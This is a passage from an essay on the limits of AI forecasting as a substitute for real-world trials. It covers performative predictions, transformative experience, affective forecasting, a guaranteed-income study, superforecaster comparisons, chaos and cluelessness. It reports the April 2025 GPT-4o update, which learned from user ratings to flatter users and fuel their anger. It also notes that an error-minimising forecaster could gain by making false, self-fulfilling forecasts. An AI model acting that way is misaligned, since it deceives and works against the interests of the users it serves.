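| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The forecast of 60% comes true, but twice as many borrowers default as with a forecast of 0%. The forecast of 100% has the smallest error even though it is false, because it causes so many borrowers to default that their behaviour becomes easier to predict. An AI trained only to minimise this error would have a reason to forecast 100% if it could work out how its forecasts affect borrowers.

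*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that this problem can arise with any scoring method that would reward only honest forecasts if the forecasts had no influence, not just with squared errors. Searching for a stable model can also lead to bad results. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods for finding a stable model arrive at the model with the largest error once people have reacted.

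Some of the most useful forecasts are meant to prevent what they predict. Schools in Wisconsin use a system that predicts which pupils are at risk of dropping out. If a school responds to a warning with help that enables the pupil to graduate, the warning looks like a mistake. Judging the system only by how many of its warnings came true would penalise it for the pupils it had helped.

### Learning how people react

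To predict the effects of a large policy or a public forecast, an AI needs to know how people will respond to it. Years of attendance records from before the swimming pool's first forecast would show how busy the pool usually was, but not how people react to a forecast. Publishing two forecasts would be a small experiment that revealed this, if attendance were known to change in a straight line with the forecast and nothing else affected it. In the strong case, the forecast of 50 led to attendance of 25 and the forecast of 25 led to 62.5, so the slope is −1.5 and a forecast of 40 would be accurate.

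Even a large dataset may lack the variation needed to tell how a score affects people. If a bank's score is a smooth, fixed function of an applicant's records, applicants with the same records always get the same score, and nobody can see how they would have fared with a different one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers can separate the effects of the score and the records if the bank has randomised its scores suitably. Under some conditions, a score with only a few possible values also makes this possible.

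A forecaster can often model people's reactions without testing the new policy, as Todd and Wolpin did for school grants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe evidence that even a somewhat inaccurate model of people's reactions can beat trial and error when data are scarce. They also warn that the usual assumption that everyone responds perfectly rationally can lead a model to predict sudden jumps in behaviour that do not happen in practice.

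Another reply is that many policies provoke little reaction. Crépon and colleagues cite a study of Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people that found no significant effect on others in the same areas, and a study of an online job market that found little displacement of other workers. But studies in Denmark and elsewhere in France found signs of displacement. One school's new reading lessons are unlikely to affect wages, prices or anyone outside the school, so a forecaster can usually ignore such effects.

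How much a forecast changes the outcome depends on who sees it, as Morgenstern recognised. An AI that privately advises one town about tutoring can ignore the chance that its forecast will change how the children respond. If the same AI told most of the job seekers in a region which employer was most likely to hire them, they would apply there and the advice would stop being true.

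## Can anyone know what is good for a person before that person has lived it?

Even if an AI could correctly predict all the results of an action, including how people would react, someone would still have to judge whether those results were good for the people affected.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. An AI tells her how much she will earn and sleep with a child and without one, how her mood will vary from day to day, and what she will want at 50. If well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, this forecast contains nearly everything she needs, although she still has to weigh the pleasures against the pains, which can be hard. The novelist Zadie Smith, for example, described the joy of having a child as a mixture of terror, pain and delight.

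If well-being is getting what one wants, the woman also needs to know which of her wants count, because those she has now may differ from those she will have as a mother. And if some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, even a perfect forecast is useful only to someone who knows what those things are and how much each matters. The philosopher Scanlon (2011) argues in *Accounting for a Good Life* that no poll can settle which of these accounts is right, because that depends on the arguments for an account and not on how many people believe it. More data on what people enjoy or want would not settle it either.

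### Transformative experience

In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people cannot judge the value of some experiences before having them. Paul's main example is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these experiences change a person in two ways. They teach the person what something is like, which nobody can learn any other way, just as nobody can know the taste of Vegemite without eating it. They also change what the person cares about.

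Decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice, tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For the woman, this might be

value of having a child = P(easy) × V(easy) + P(hard) × V(hard)

A forecaster can supply the probabilities, but Paul argues that the values depend largely on what being a parent would be like for the woman deciding, which she cannot know yet. She therefore cannot fill in V(easy) or V(hard), so she cannot do the calculation. Even if she could, she would be using her present preferences, which the child may change.

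Asking people who have had an experience does not fully settle whether it would be good for someone who has not. In Paul (2019), *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Dracula offers someone the chance to become a vampire. His followers, who have already made the change, think the choice is easy. But they judge by a vampire's tastes, which the person deciding does not have.

#### Replies to Paul

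Some philosophers think people can know more beforehand than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that a woman may have helped to raise a much younger brother or watched a close friend become a parent. Nathaniel Sharadin notes that parents are often short of sleep and money, and many people already know how that feels. Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. Paul replied to Harman that someone with enough similar experience has already been through the transformation, so parenthood would not be transformative for her. The objections to Paul are least convincing for experiences with no close parallel, such as hearing for the first time.

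Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply differently, using the example of a box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but cannot describe it. The three argue that it is reasonable to look inside without knowing what the experience is like, because we know it will be good. Paul (2019) answers that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother does not tell her what being a mother will be like, and that people often want to know this before making such a choice. Paul also thinks people should make these choices using values they themselves have assigned.

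That answer is stronger when a person is choosing for herself than when someone else wants to know what will be good for her. An obstetrician who has never given birth can know that pain relief helps most women who ask for it. An AI could know the value of an experience in the same way, without knowing how it feels. But people can know the value of the box only because others have looked inside, and the reply doesn't explain how anyone could value an experience that nobody has had.

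Paul's solution is for the woman to ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this seems to leave out the interests of the child. Paul's solution also makes living through the experience part of the reason for choosing it, and no forecast could replace living through it.

### How well do people predict their own feelings?

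Most choices are much less dramatic, and psychologists have tested whether people can foresee how ordinary events will make them feel. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, report that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings, which they call the impact bias. One cause is that people concentrate on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives. Another is that they come to terms with events, especially bad ones, faster than they expect.

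College football fans overestimated how much their team's win or loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Asking them to consider what else would be on their minds reduced the error but did not remove it.

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that part of the bias comes from how researchers ask the questions. A researcher might ask people how happy they will feel in general if their candidate wins an election. Many people think this means how happy they will feel about the win. After the election, the researcher asks how happy they are, without mentioning the result. For these people, the researcher is comparing a prediction of happiness about the win with a report of general happiness.

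To test this, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain to predict how they would feel after the 2008 US presidential election, then to report how they felt once it was over. Students predicted accurately when both questions were about their feelings towards the result, but overestimated how strongly they would feel when both were about their feelings in general. Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies and found a similar pattern.

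| What people reported | When | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 SD |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 SD |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 SD |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 SD |

Only the first of these overestimates was clearly different from zero.

Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they made the suggested changes. Both sides accept that people tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. They disagree about how large the error is and whether people also misjudge their feelings about the event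 itself.

The two kinds of feeling can differ greatly. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries a few months before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday moods did not change, but when researchers asked about the attacks, they reported intense sadness, anxiety and anger. Someone who had predicted only their everyday moods, even correctly, would have missed these feelings.

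### Why a stranger's report can beat imagination

Attempts to make people better at imagining the future have mostly failed, according to the Harvard Gazette (2009), so Gilbert and his colleagues tested an alternative to imagination. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes how they sent 33 female students on five-minute speed dates, each with one of eight men. Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and read his profile. Others learned only how much another woman, whom they had never met, had enjoyed her date with him.

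*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) reports that the women who had only the stranger's report predicted their own enjoyment more accurately than those who had information about the event. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, found the same result. Participants and independent judges both wrongly expected information about the event to be more useful than the stranger's report. The experiments were small, with 25 and 88 predictions, and the strangers were fellow students, who may have had similar tastes.

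If one report is useful, many should be better. Suppose people rate an experience from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of s. If we use the average of n randomly chosen people's ratings to predict someone else's, the typical error is

s × √(1 + 1/n)

With s = 20, the typical error is about 28 points with one report, 21 with ten, and 20 with a million. Collecting more reports removes the error that comes from asking an unusual person. An AI can combine far more reports than any person could collect, and LLMs have learned from a huge number of written accounts of people's lives.

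But the error never falls below 20 points, because that is how much people differ. To do better, the predictor must know which differences matter. If half of all people rate a noisy holiday resort at about 80 and the other half at about 40, the average of 60 is wrong for almost everyone. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should not expect a 50% chance of a miraculous experience. With a transformative experience, it may not be obvious which group a person belongs to.

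People who report on an experience may also differ from those who have avoided it. Many parents wanted children, so even if they were all happy, a woman who has never wanted a child could not safely assume she would be happy too.

### When the action changes what people want

Pooled reports are harder to interpret when the experience has changed the people giving them. Suppose a girl in a farming village wants to stay near her family, but her parents could send her to a school in a distant city. An AI correctly forecasts that she would come to prefer city life if she went. The table shows how good each future would be according to her preferences now and those she would have later.

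| | By her present preferences | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the village | 60 | 60 |
| Goes to the school | 40 | 80 |

Her present preferences favour the village, but her later ones favour the school. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, the philosopher Pettigrew tried to adapt decision theory to such cases, and later proposed that people should give some weight to the preferences of their past, present and future selves. If w is the weight on the girl's later preferences, the school is worth 40(1 − w) + 80w, which is more than 60 whenever w is above 0.5. The AI cannot get w from the forecast that supplied all the numbers in the table.

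The calculation also assumes that 60 points before the change and 80 points after it are on the same scale. Paul doubts that such comparisons are always possible, and objects that Pettigrew's method treats people's future selves as if they were strangers. The second objection matters less when a government or an AI is trying to judge what is good for somebody else.

Even after living a life, a person may be unable to tell whether it was better for her than another, because different lives can produce people who each prefer the life they had. Parents of a deaf child often have to decide before the child is three whether to choose a cochlear implant, a device that gives some access to sound. A child who gets one may grow up glad to belong to the hearing world, and the same child without one might have grown up glad to belong to a Deaf community. If so, she would later approve of either choice,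 and her approval could not show which was better for her. A programme judged by its participants' later approval could even pass by persuading them to like it.

A person may also reject in advance the judgment of the person they will become. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. A forecast that he will be content as a landowner would only confirm his fears.

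#### People who are content with little

People can also adjust their wishes to poor circumstances. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want only what seems possible, so their satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. An AI might correctly forecast that girls kept out of school will be as satisfied at 30 as girls who attend, but that alone wouldn't show that school did nothing for the girls who attended.

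Contented people are not necessarily deceiving themselves. Many disabled people say their lives are good, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that disability in itself makes a person different, not worse off. But researchers cannot tell from a satisfaction survey whether people have good lives or low expectations. It helps to know whether people still prefer their way of life when they understand the alternatives and are able to choose them. However, they often have to try an alternative to understand it properly, and trying it may change what they prefer.

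### Experiments in living

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought societies should learn about good lives by letting people try different ones, as long as they did not injure others. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" because people are fallible and usually see only part of the truth, including about how to live.

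In an ordinary trial, researchers decide beforehand which outcomes count as good. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Anderson (1991) reads Mill as proposing a more ambitious kind of experiment, in which people also test their ideas about which outcomes are worth having. Anderson's main example is Mill's own life, as Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*.

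Mill's father brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. In *Crisis In My Mental History One Stage Onward*, a chapter of his autobiography, Mill recalls being taught that people come to love or hate things by associating them with pleasure or pain. When he was 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a depression. Bentham's theory did not help him out of it, but poetry later did. Mill came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

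Anderson reads Mill's crisis as evidence against Bentham's account of the good. A better account had to make sense to Mill and explain both why he had broken down and why he recovered. If this is right, even a perfect forecast of the young Mill's achievements would not have shown him what was wrong with Bentham's account, because he would have used that account to judge the forecast. He learned what was wrong with it by living according to it.

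However, one life is weak evidence. Mill might have recovered without the poetry, and nobody can compare him with a Mill who had a different upbringing. At most, his experience could show that Bentham's account failed him, not that it fails for everyone. As Scanlon's point about polls suggests, someone still has to argue about what an experience shows. For example, a follower of Bentham could reply that poetry simply gave Mill more pleasure.

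Who runs the experiment also matters. Schliesser contrasts Mill with Robert Owen, who managed the Scottish mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed and educated his workers and had their children start work later. He called the village an experiment and thought it proved principles that would apply everywhere. The mills were very profitable, but Owen had decided in advance what a good worker's life was and taught the villagers to accept it. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon interprets Mill's experiments as a continuing search in which people with different values develop new ways of living together. An AI that chose both the programme and the measure of its success would be running an experiment closer to Owen's.

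### Three years of guaranteed income

The American guaranteed-income trial mentioned earlier shows how much a judgement about whether something was good for people can depend on which outcome is measured. Starting in November 2020, two non-profits gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month each for three years, which raised their household income by about 40%. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month each. The table combines results from Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, and Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*.

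| Outcome | Difference from the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Income, excluding the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Share working or looking for work | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Working time | 1 to 2 hours a week less |
| Leisure | Grew more than any other use of time |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |
| Spending | Higher in most categories |
| Hospital and dental care | Used more |
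| Stress and food security | Large improvements that soon faded |
| Physical health | No improvement |
| Reported well-being | Higher in the first year only |

Someone who thinks well-being means feeling good might conclude that the money helped for about a year. Someone who thinks it means getting what one wants could point out that recipients spent more, worked a little less and were more likely to move to a different area, apparently because they preferred to. OpenResearch, the organisation behind the study, emphasised that recipients had more freedom to make decisions that suited their lives. Someone who considers work an important part of a good life might count the fall in employment as a harm.

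Before the results came out, economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research had made fairly accurate forecasts of the effects on how much people worked. Their forecasts could not show whether a parent who works two hours less each week is better or worse off.

Vivalt and colleagues think the gains in well-being probably faded because people got used to having more money. Another possibility is that recipients began to judge their lives by a higher standard. That seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because the positive and negative feelings they reported followed the same pattern. The fading may not happen everywhere. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports that in a trial among Black women in Georgia, recipients still had less mental distress and better sleep than the comparison group after two years.

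If the larger study had ended after one year, Vivalt and colleagues note, they might have reached a different conclusion about well-being.

### An AI update that people liked

People's approval of something can also be a poor guide to whether it benefits them. Most of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study praised it, although it seems to have harmed them.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the model. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong with an answer, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them.

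Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it, and the model generally did well on the company's automated tests of its behaviour. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users even when that means being dishonest or acting against their interests. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and completed the launch on 25 April.

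The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Within two days OpenAI concluded that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI first said, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

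OpenAI withdrew the update because of how the model behaved and the risks this created, not because a study had found that users' lives had got worse, so the size of any harm is unknown. But the results of a test on real users supported the launch, and an AI that had perfectly forecast users' reactions would have recommended it too, because both would have measured whether users liked the answers. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when users react well in such tests.

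## Would a far more intelligent AI still need to try things?

Some mistakes today's AI systems make come from poor reasoning about known facts, and a far more intelligent AI would make fewer of them. Whether it would still need to try things depends on how much of the answer is missing from existing data and appears only when somebody acts.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His Technium essay *Thinkism* argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age just by thinking about all the existing research, because it does not contain enough data. Experiments have to supply the rest, and most experiments on living things take days, months or years. Kelly expects computers to simulate cells much faster than real cells live, but researchers would still have to check the simulations against real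 cells.

### Getting more from the same data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the test for conscious simulations, thinks people underestimate how much a better reasoner could learn from the same evidence. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", people living in a simulation receive a few pictures from the much slower beings who run it. They have years to study each picture, and they work out a great deal about the world outside. Yudkowsky also suggests that after three video frames of a falling apple, an ideal reasoner would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. But many other theories would fit three frames equally well, so the reasoner would not yet know that general relativity is true.

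Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more practical answer in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI. They accept that a very fast thinker would sometimes have to wait for results. In their comparison, a shopper spends two hours travelling by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, so the shopper finishes only 2.5 times sooner. But Yudkowsky and Soares think an intelligent AI could also reduce the waiting, in several ways:

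- It could find the answer in old observations. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about, so careful thinkers had good evidence for it before the famous eclipse measurements of 1919.
- It could find a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests at the same time.
- It could skip the test by choosing something that works whichever guess is right. A town that doesn't know whether children miss tutoring because they are hungry or because they can't get home could offer both a meal and a bus.

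These methods would make many experiments unnecessary, but they are less useful when the effects are slow. A town can tutor a thousand children at once, but it still has to wait ten years to observe the tutoring's ten-year effects.

### How much room is there for better prediction?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to assume that people are close to them. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's list of experts, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while counsellors, clinical psychologists, parole officers and behavioural researchers perform badly.

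Shanteau's explanation is about feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, but a counsellor seldom learns how a client would have fared without counselling. A far more intelligent AI would have the same problem if it learned only from counsellors' records. It would need trial results to find out which of its predictions were wrong, so even an AI meant to replace trials would probably depend on many of them.

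Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He listed five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- the slow pace of the outside world, including cells, animals and people
- missing data
- systems that are too complex or chaotic to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change
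- the laws of physics

Amodei still expected powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, partly because he thought it could find ways around some of these limits. He argued, for example, that drug trials are slow largely because most drugs have only slight benefits, which are hard to measure.

The arithmetic supports him, because a trial needs roughly 16 / d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 SD requires about 1,600 people per group, but an effect of 0.5 SD requires only 64. An AI that designed much better treatments could therefore test them on far fewer people. But a small trial can easily miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, there is only a 6% chance that it will injure anyone in a trial that gives it to 64 people. Researchers would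 also have to wait just as long for a slow disease to develop.

### Proofs and drugs

AI has made some of its most impressive progress in mathematics. In November 2026, AI was central to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in the subject. This is consistent with Kelly's argument, because a computer can check a proof without any new facts about the world. An AI can therefore quickly try a huge number of arguments and learn which ones work.

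Other kinds of work have no such check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Forecasting a programme's effect falls between the two, because a trial can verify the forecast but may take years.

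Drug development includes both fast and slow steps. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks the protein. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, going from the discovery of the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months.

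The next steps needed patients. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in an early trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result was encouraging, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients. *AI Meets IPF* notes that several other drugs for the disease have failed in late trials over the past decade.

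In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and compare a daily dose with a placebo over 52 weeks. Even if AI had designed the drug in a day instead of 18 months, the trial would still have to follow each patient for a year. The heart drugs in CAST affected the heartbeat as intended, and only a trial showed that they killed patients.

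Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials delay the benefits of AI, but they object to ending the discussion there. They want researchers to ask how to speed up drug testing, including what prevents more of it from being done by computer.

### AI has caught up with the best human forecasters

Researchers have also compared AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Some questions were about the future values of published data, such as share prices. Others came from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and on these a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

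The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical method to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams, and seldom updated their forecasts. It adds that AI systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

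The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI bots compete on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for a team of the best bots. A score of zero means the team did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
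| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between the professional forecasters and the bots is so small that chance could easily explain it, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Some sceptics have changed their minds, including de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. In 2025 he wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks it is close.

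#### From events to effects

Predicting an event is easier than predicting what difference an action would make, and success at the first may not carry over to the second. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Experts told him that AI was improving but probably still behind top superforecasters. Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead, as the decision market for the family service showed. As a possible remedy, Alexander describes having an AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the action. At least one company does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

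*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on simulated worlds, where the true effects can be known. In one test, a disease was spreading among 5,000 simulated people, and the models forecast how many new infections there would be if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population were vaccinated. Lee and colleagues then ran each simulation 1,000 times to find the true range of results. All 23 models in the main comparison did better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better.

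Greater capability seems to help with predicting effects, at least when the description of the world includes its main rules. But only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of equations for epidemics when nobody was vaccinated. On questions about rare events in a strategy game with five competing civilisations, nine models beat forecasts based on averages from other games, but none did on the other kinds of question. Lee and colleagues ran the models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

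### Chaos

Other limits would remain even for an ideal reasoner. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until they ruin the forecast. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from a printout, which gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the original.

Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days. If the error starts at e₀, then after t days it is

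e₀ × 2^(t/2)

If thermometers are off by 0.1 degrees and the error in a forecast doubles every two days, the forecast will be off by 3.2 degrees after 10 days. If a forecast is useless at that point, thermometers 1,000 times more precise would keep it useful for about 30 days, because the error would have to double about ten more times (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Another 1,000-fold improvement would add only about 20 days. The gain would be smaller still in the real atmosphere, where very small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

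An AI could improve the equations and use the measurements better, but it could not remove measurement errors by thinking. Sotala notes that the same reasoning may apply to human societies, although nobody knows how quickly errors grow there.

Chaos mainly prevents forecasts of individual cases. Nobody can say how warm London will be on 5 July 2040, but its average July temperature will almost certainly be higher than its average January temperature. Similarly, a chance meeting may change one pupil's life without changing the average effect of tutoring on thousands of pupils. A trial can measure that average without predicting what will happen to each pupil, because researchers wait and see how the pupils fare.

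Averages are less reliable when people influence one another. In Granovetter's example, attendance at tutoring falls from 100 children to one because one child is slightly more reluctant. A trial in a single town would show only one possible outcome, so researchers would need to test the programme in many towns.

### How predictable is one life?

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known attempt to measure how well anyone can predict people's lives. It used data from a study of American children born around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. In 2017 the organisers gave teams of scientists almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and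 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020.

The organisers scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and predicting the average for every child has an R² of 0. The best scores were only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is √0.8, or 89%, of the error from predicting the average. A simple model that used four pieces of information did almost as well as the best entries.

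Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why, and published their explanation in 2024. They divided prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error arises because families with identical records can have different outcomes. The records may leave out something important, such as a relative who helps with homework, or something may happen after the records end, such as a death in the family. Learning error arises when a model's prediction for families with a given record isn't the best one possible, often because the model was trained on too few of them. A more intelligent AI could reduce learning error, but it would need better records to reduce irreducible error.

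The contest took place before modern LLMs existed, so current AI might score higher. Later researchers have also had much richer data. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues described life2vec, an AI model trained on the health and work records of millions of Danes. In a test group in which about half the people had died within four years, the model was right about whether a person had died roughly 78% of the time. This is much better than guessing, but it doesn't show how well a similar model would predict school grades or evictions, because early death often follows illnesses that are already in a person's records.

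A model that predicts poorly for individuals can still predict well for groups. If the typical error for one child's grades is 0.89 SD and the errors are unrelated, the typical error for the average of 1,000 children is 0.89 / √1,000, or about 0.03 SD. In 2026, Chetty and colleagues built digital twins from tax records and relied on this kind of averaging to estimate the effects of job programmes. A trial also averages out the unpredictability of individual lives, but a parent can't learn from it how one child will turn out.

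### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a limit that averaging does not remove. In the preface to the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that:

- the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history
- no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow
- so no scientific method can predict the future course of history

The second step is a matter of logic, because anyone who could state today exactly what a scientist will discover next year would already have made the discovery. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

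A very intelligent AI could partly overcome this limit. A teacher can predict what a pupil will learn next year because the teacher already knows it, and an AI far ahead of human scientists could predict their discoveries for the same reason, though it could not predict its own. Even without knowing the solution to a problem, people can sometimes foresee that someone will solve it. Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

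Forecasts of this looser kind can still go badly wrong. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that, by the end of the year, AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. One miss like this could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain that way. Some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

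A discovery can change a programme's effects for everyone at once, so it can make forecasts of the average effect wrong, as well as forecasts for individuals. Suppose a trial in 2018 taught some teenagers to program and compared their earnings with a control group's until 2022. Even if it measured the effect perfectly, it could be a poor guide to how much the same lessons would raise earnings after AI began writing most code, because both groups lived in a world without that technology.

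### Consequences nobody can foresee

Small actions can also have enormous effects on people who are not yet born. The philosopher James Lenman, in a 2000 article, gives the example of a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action can affect who meets whom and when they conceive a child, and a slightly different moment would produce a different child. Those children have descendants, so the effects may not fade with time. Lenman concluded that we have almost no idea which actions have the best consequences overall.

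Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher, replied in 2016 that this is often less troubling than it seems. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but not helping might too. If we have no reason to think either choice is more likely to have that effect, the possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected value, and we can decide based on the effects we can foresee.

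But Greaves thought that some cases, which she called complex cluelessness, do not cancel so neatly. Suppose tutoring does 10 units of good for the pupils and might also cause either a benefit or a harm of 1,000,000 units in the distant future. Its expected value is

10 + (chance of the benefit − chance of the harm) × 1,000,000

If the two chances are equal, the total is 10. If the harm is more likely by 0.001 percentage points, the total falls to zero. Such imbalances are plausible because some distant effects are systematic. For example, education tends to lead women to have fewer children, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether a smaller future population would be better or worse. A more intelligent AI might weigh these arguments better than people do, but it would have no record of distant effects to check its answer against.

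This uncertainty affects forecasts of the total good an action does as well as forecasts for particular people in the future. A short trial ends before the distant consequences appear. Even a trial that ran for centuries would not measure them, because the descendants of the two groups would marry each other and live in the same changed world, leaving no comparison group.

A town that only wants to know whether tutoring will be good for its pupils can ignore most of these consequences, because they affect other people, but it still has to consider the rest of the pupils' lives. A trial can measure effects that appear late in life only if researchers follow the participants for that long, as McCord did when she traced the Cambridge-Somerville boys thirty years later.

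## When should an action be tested first, and how?

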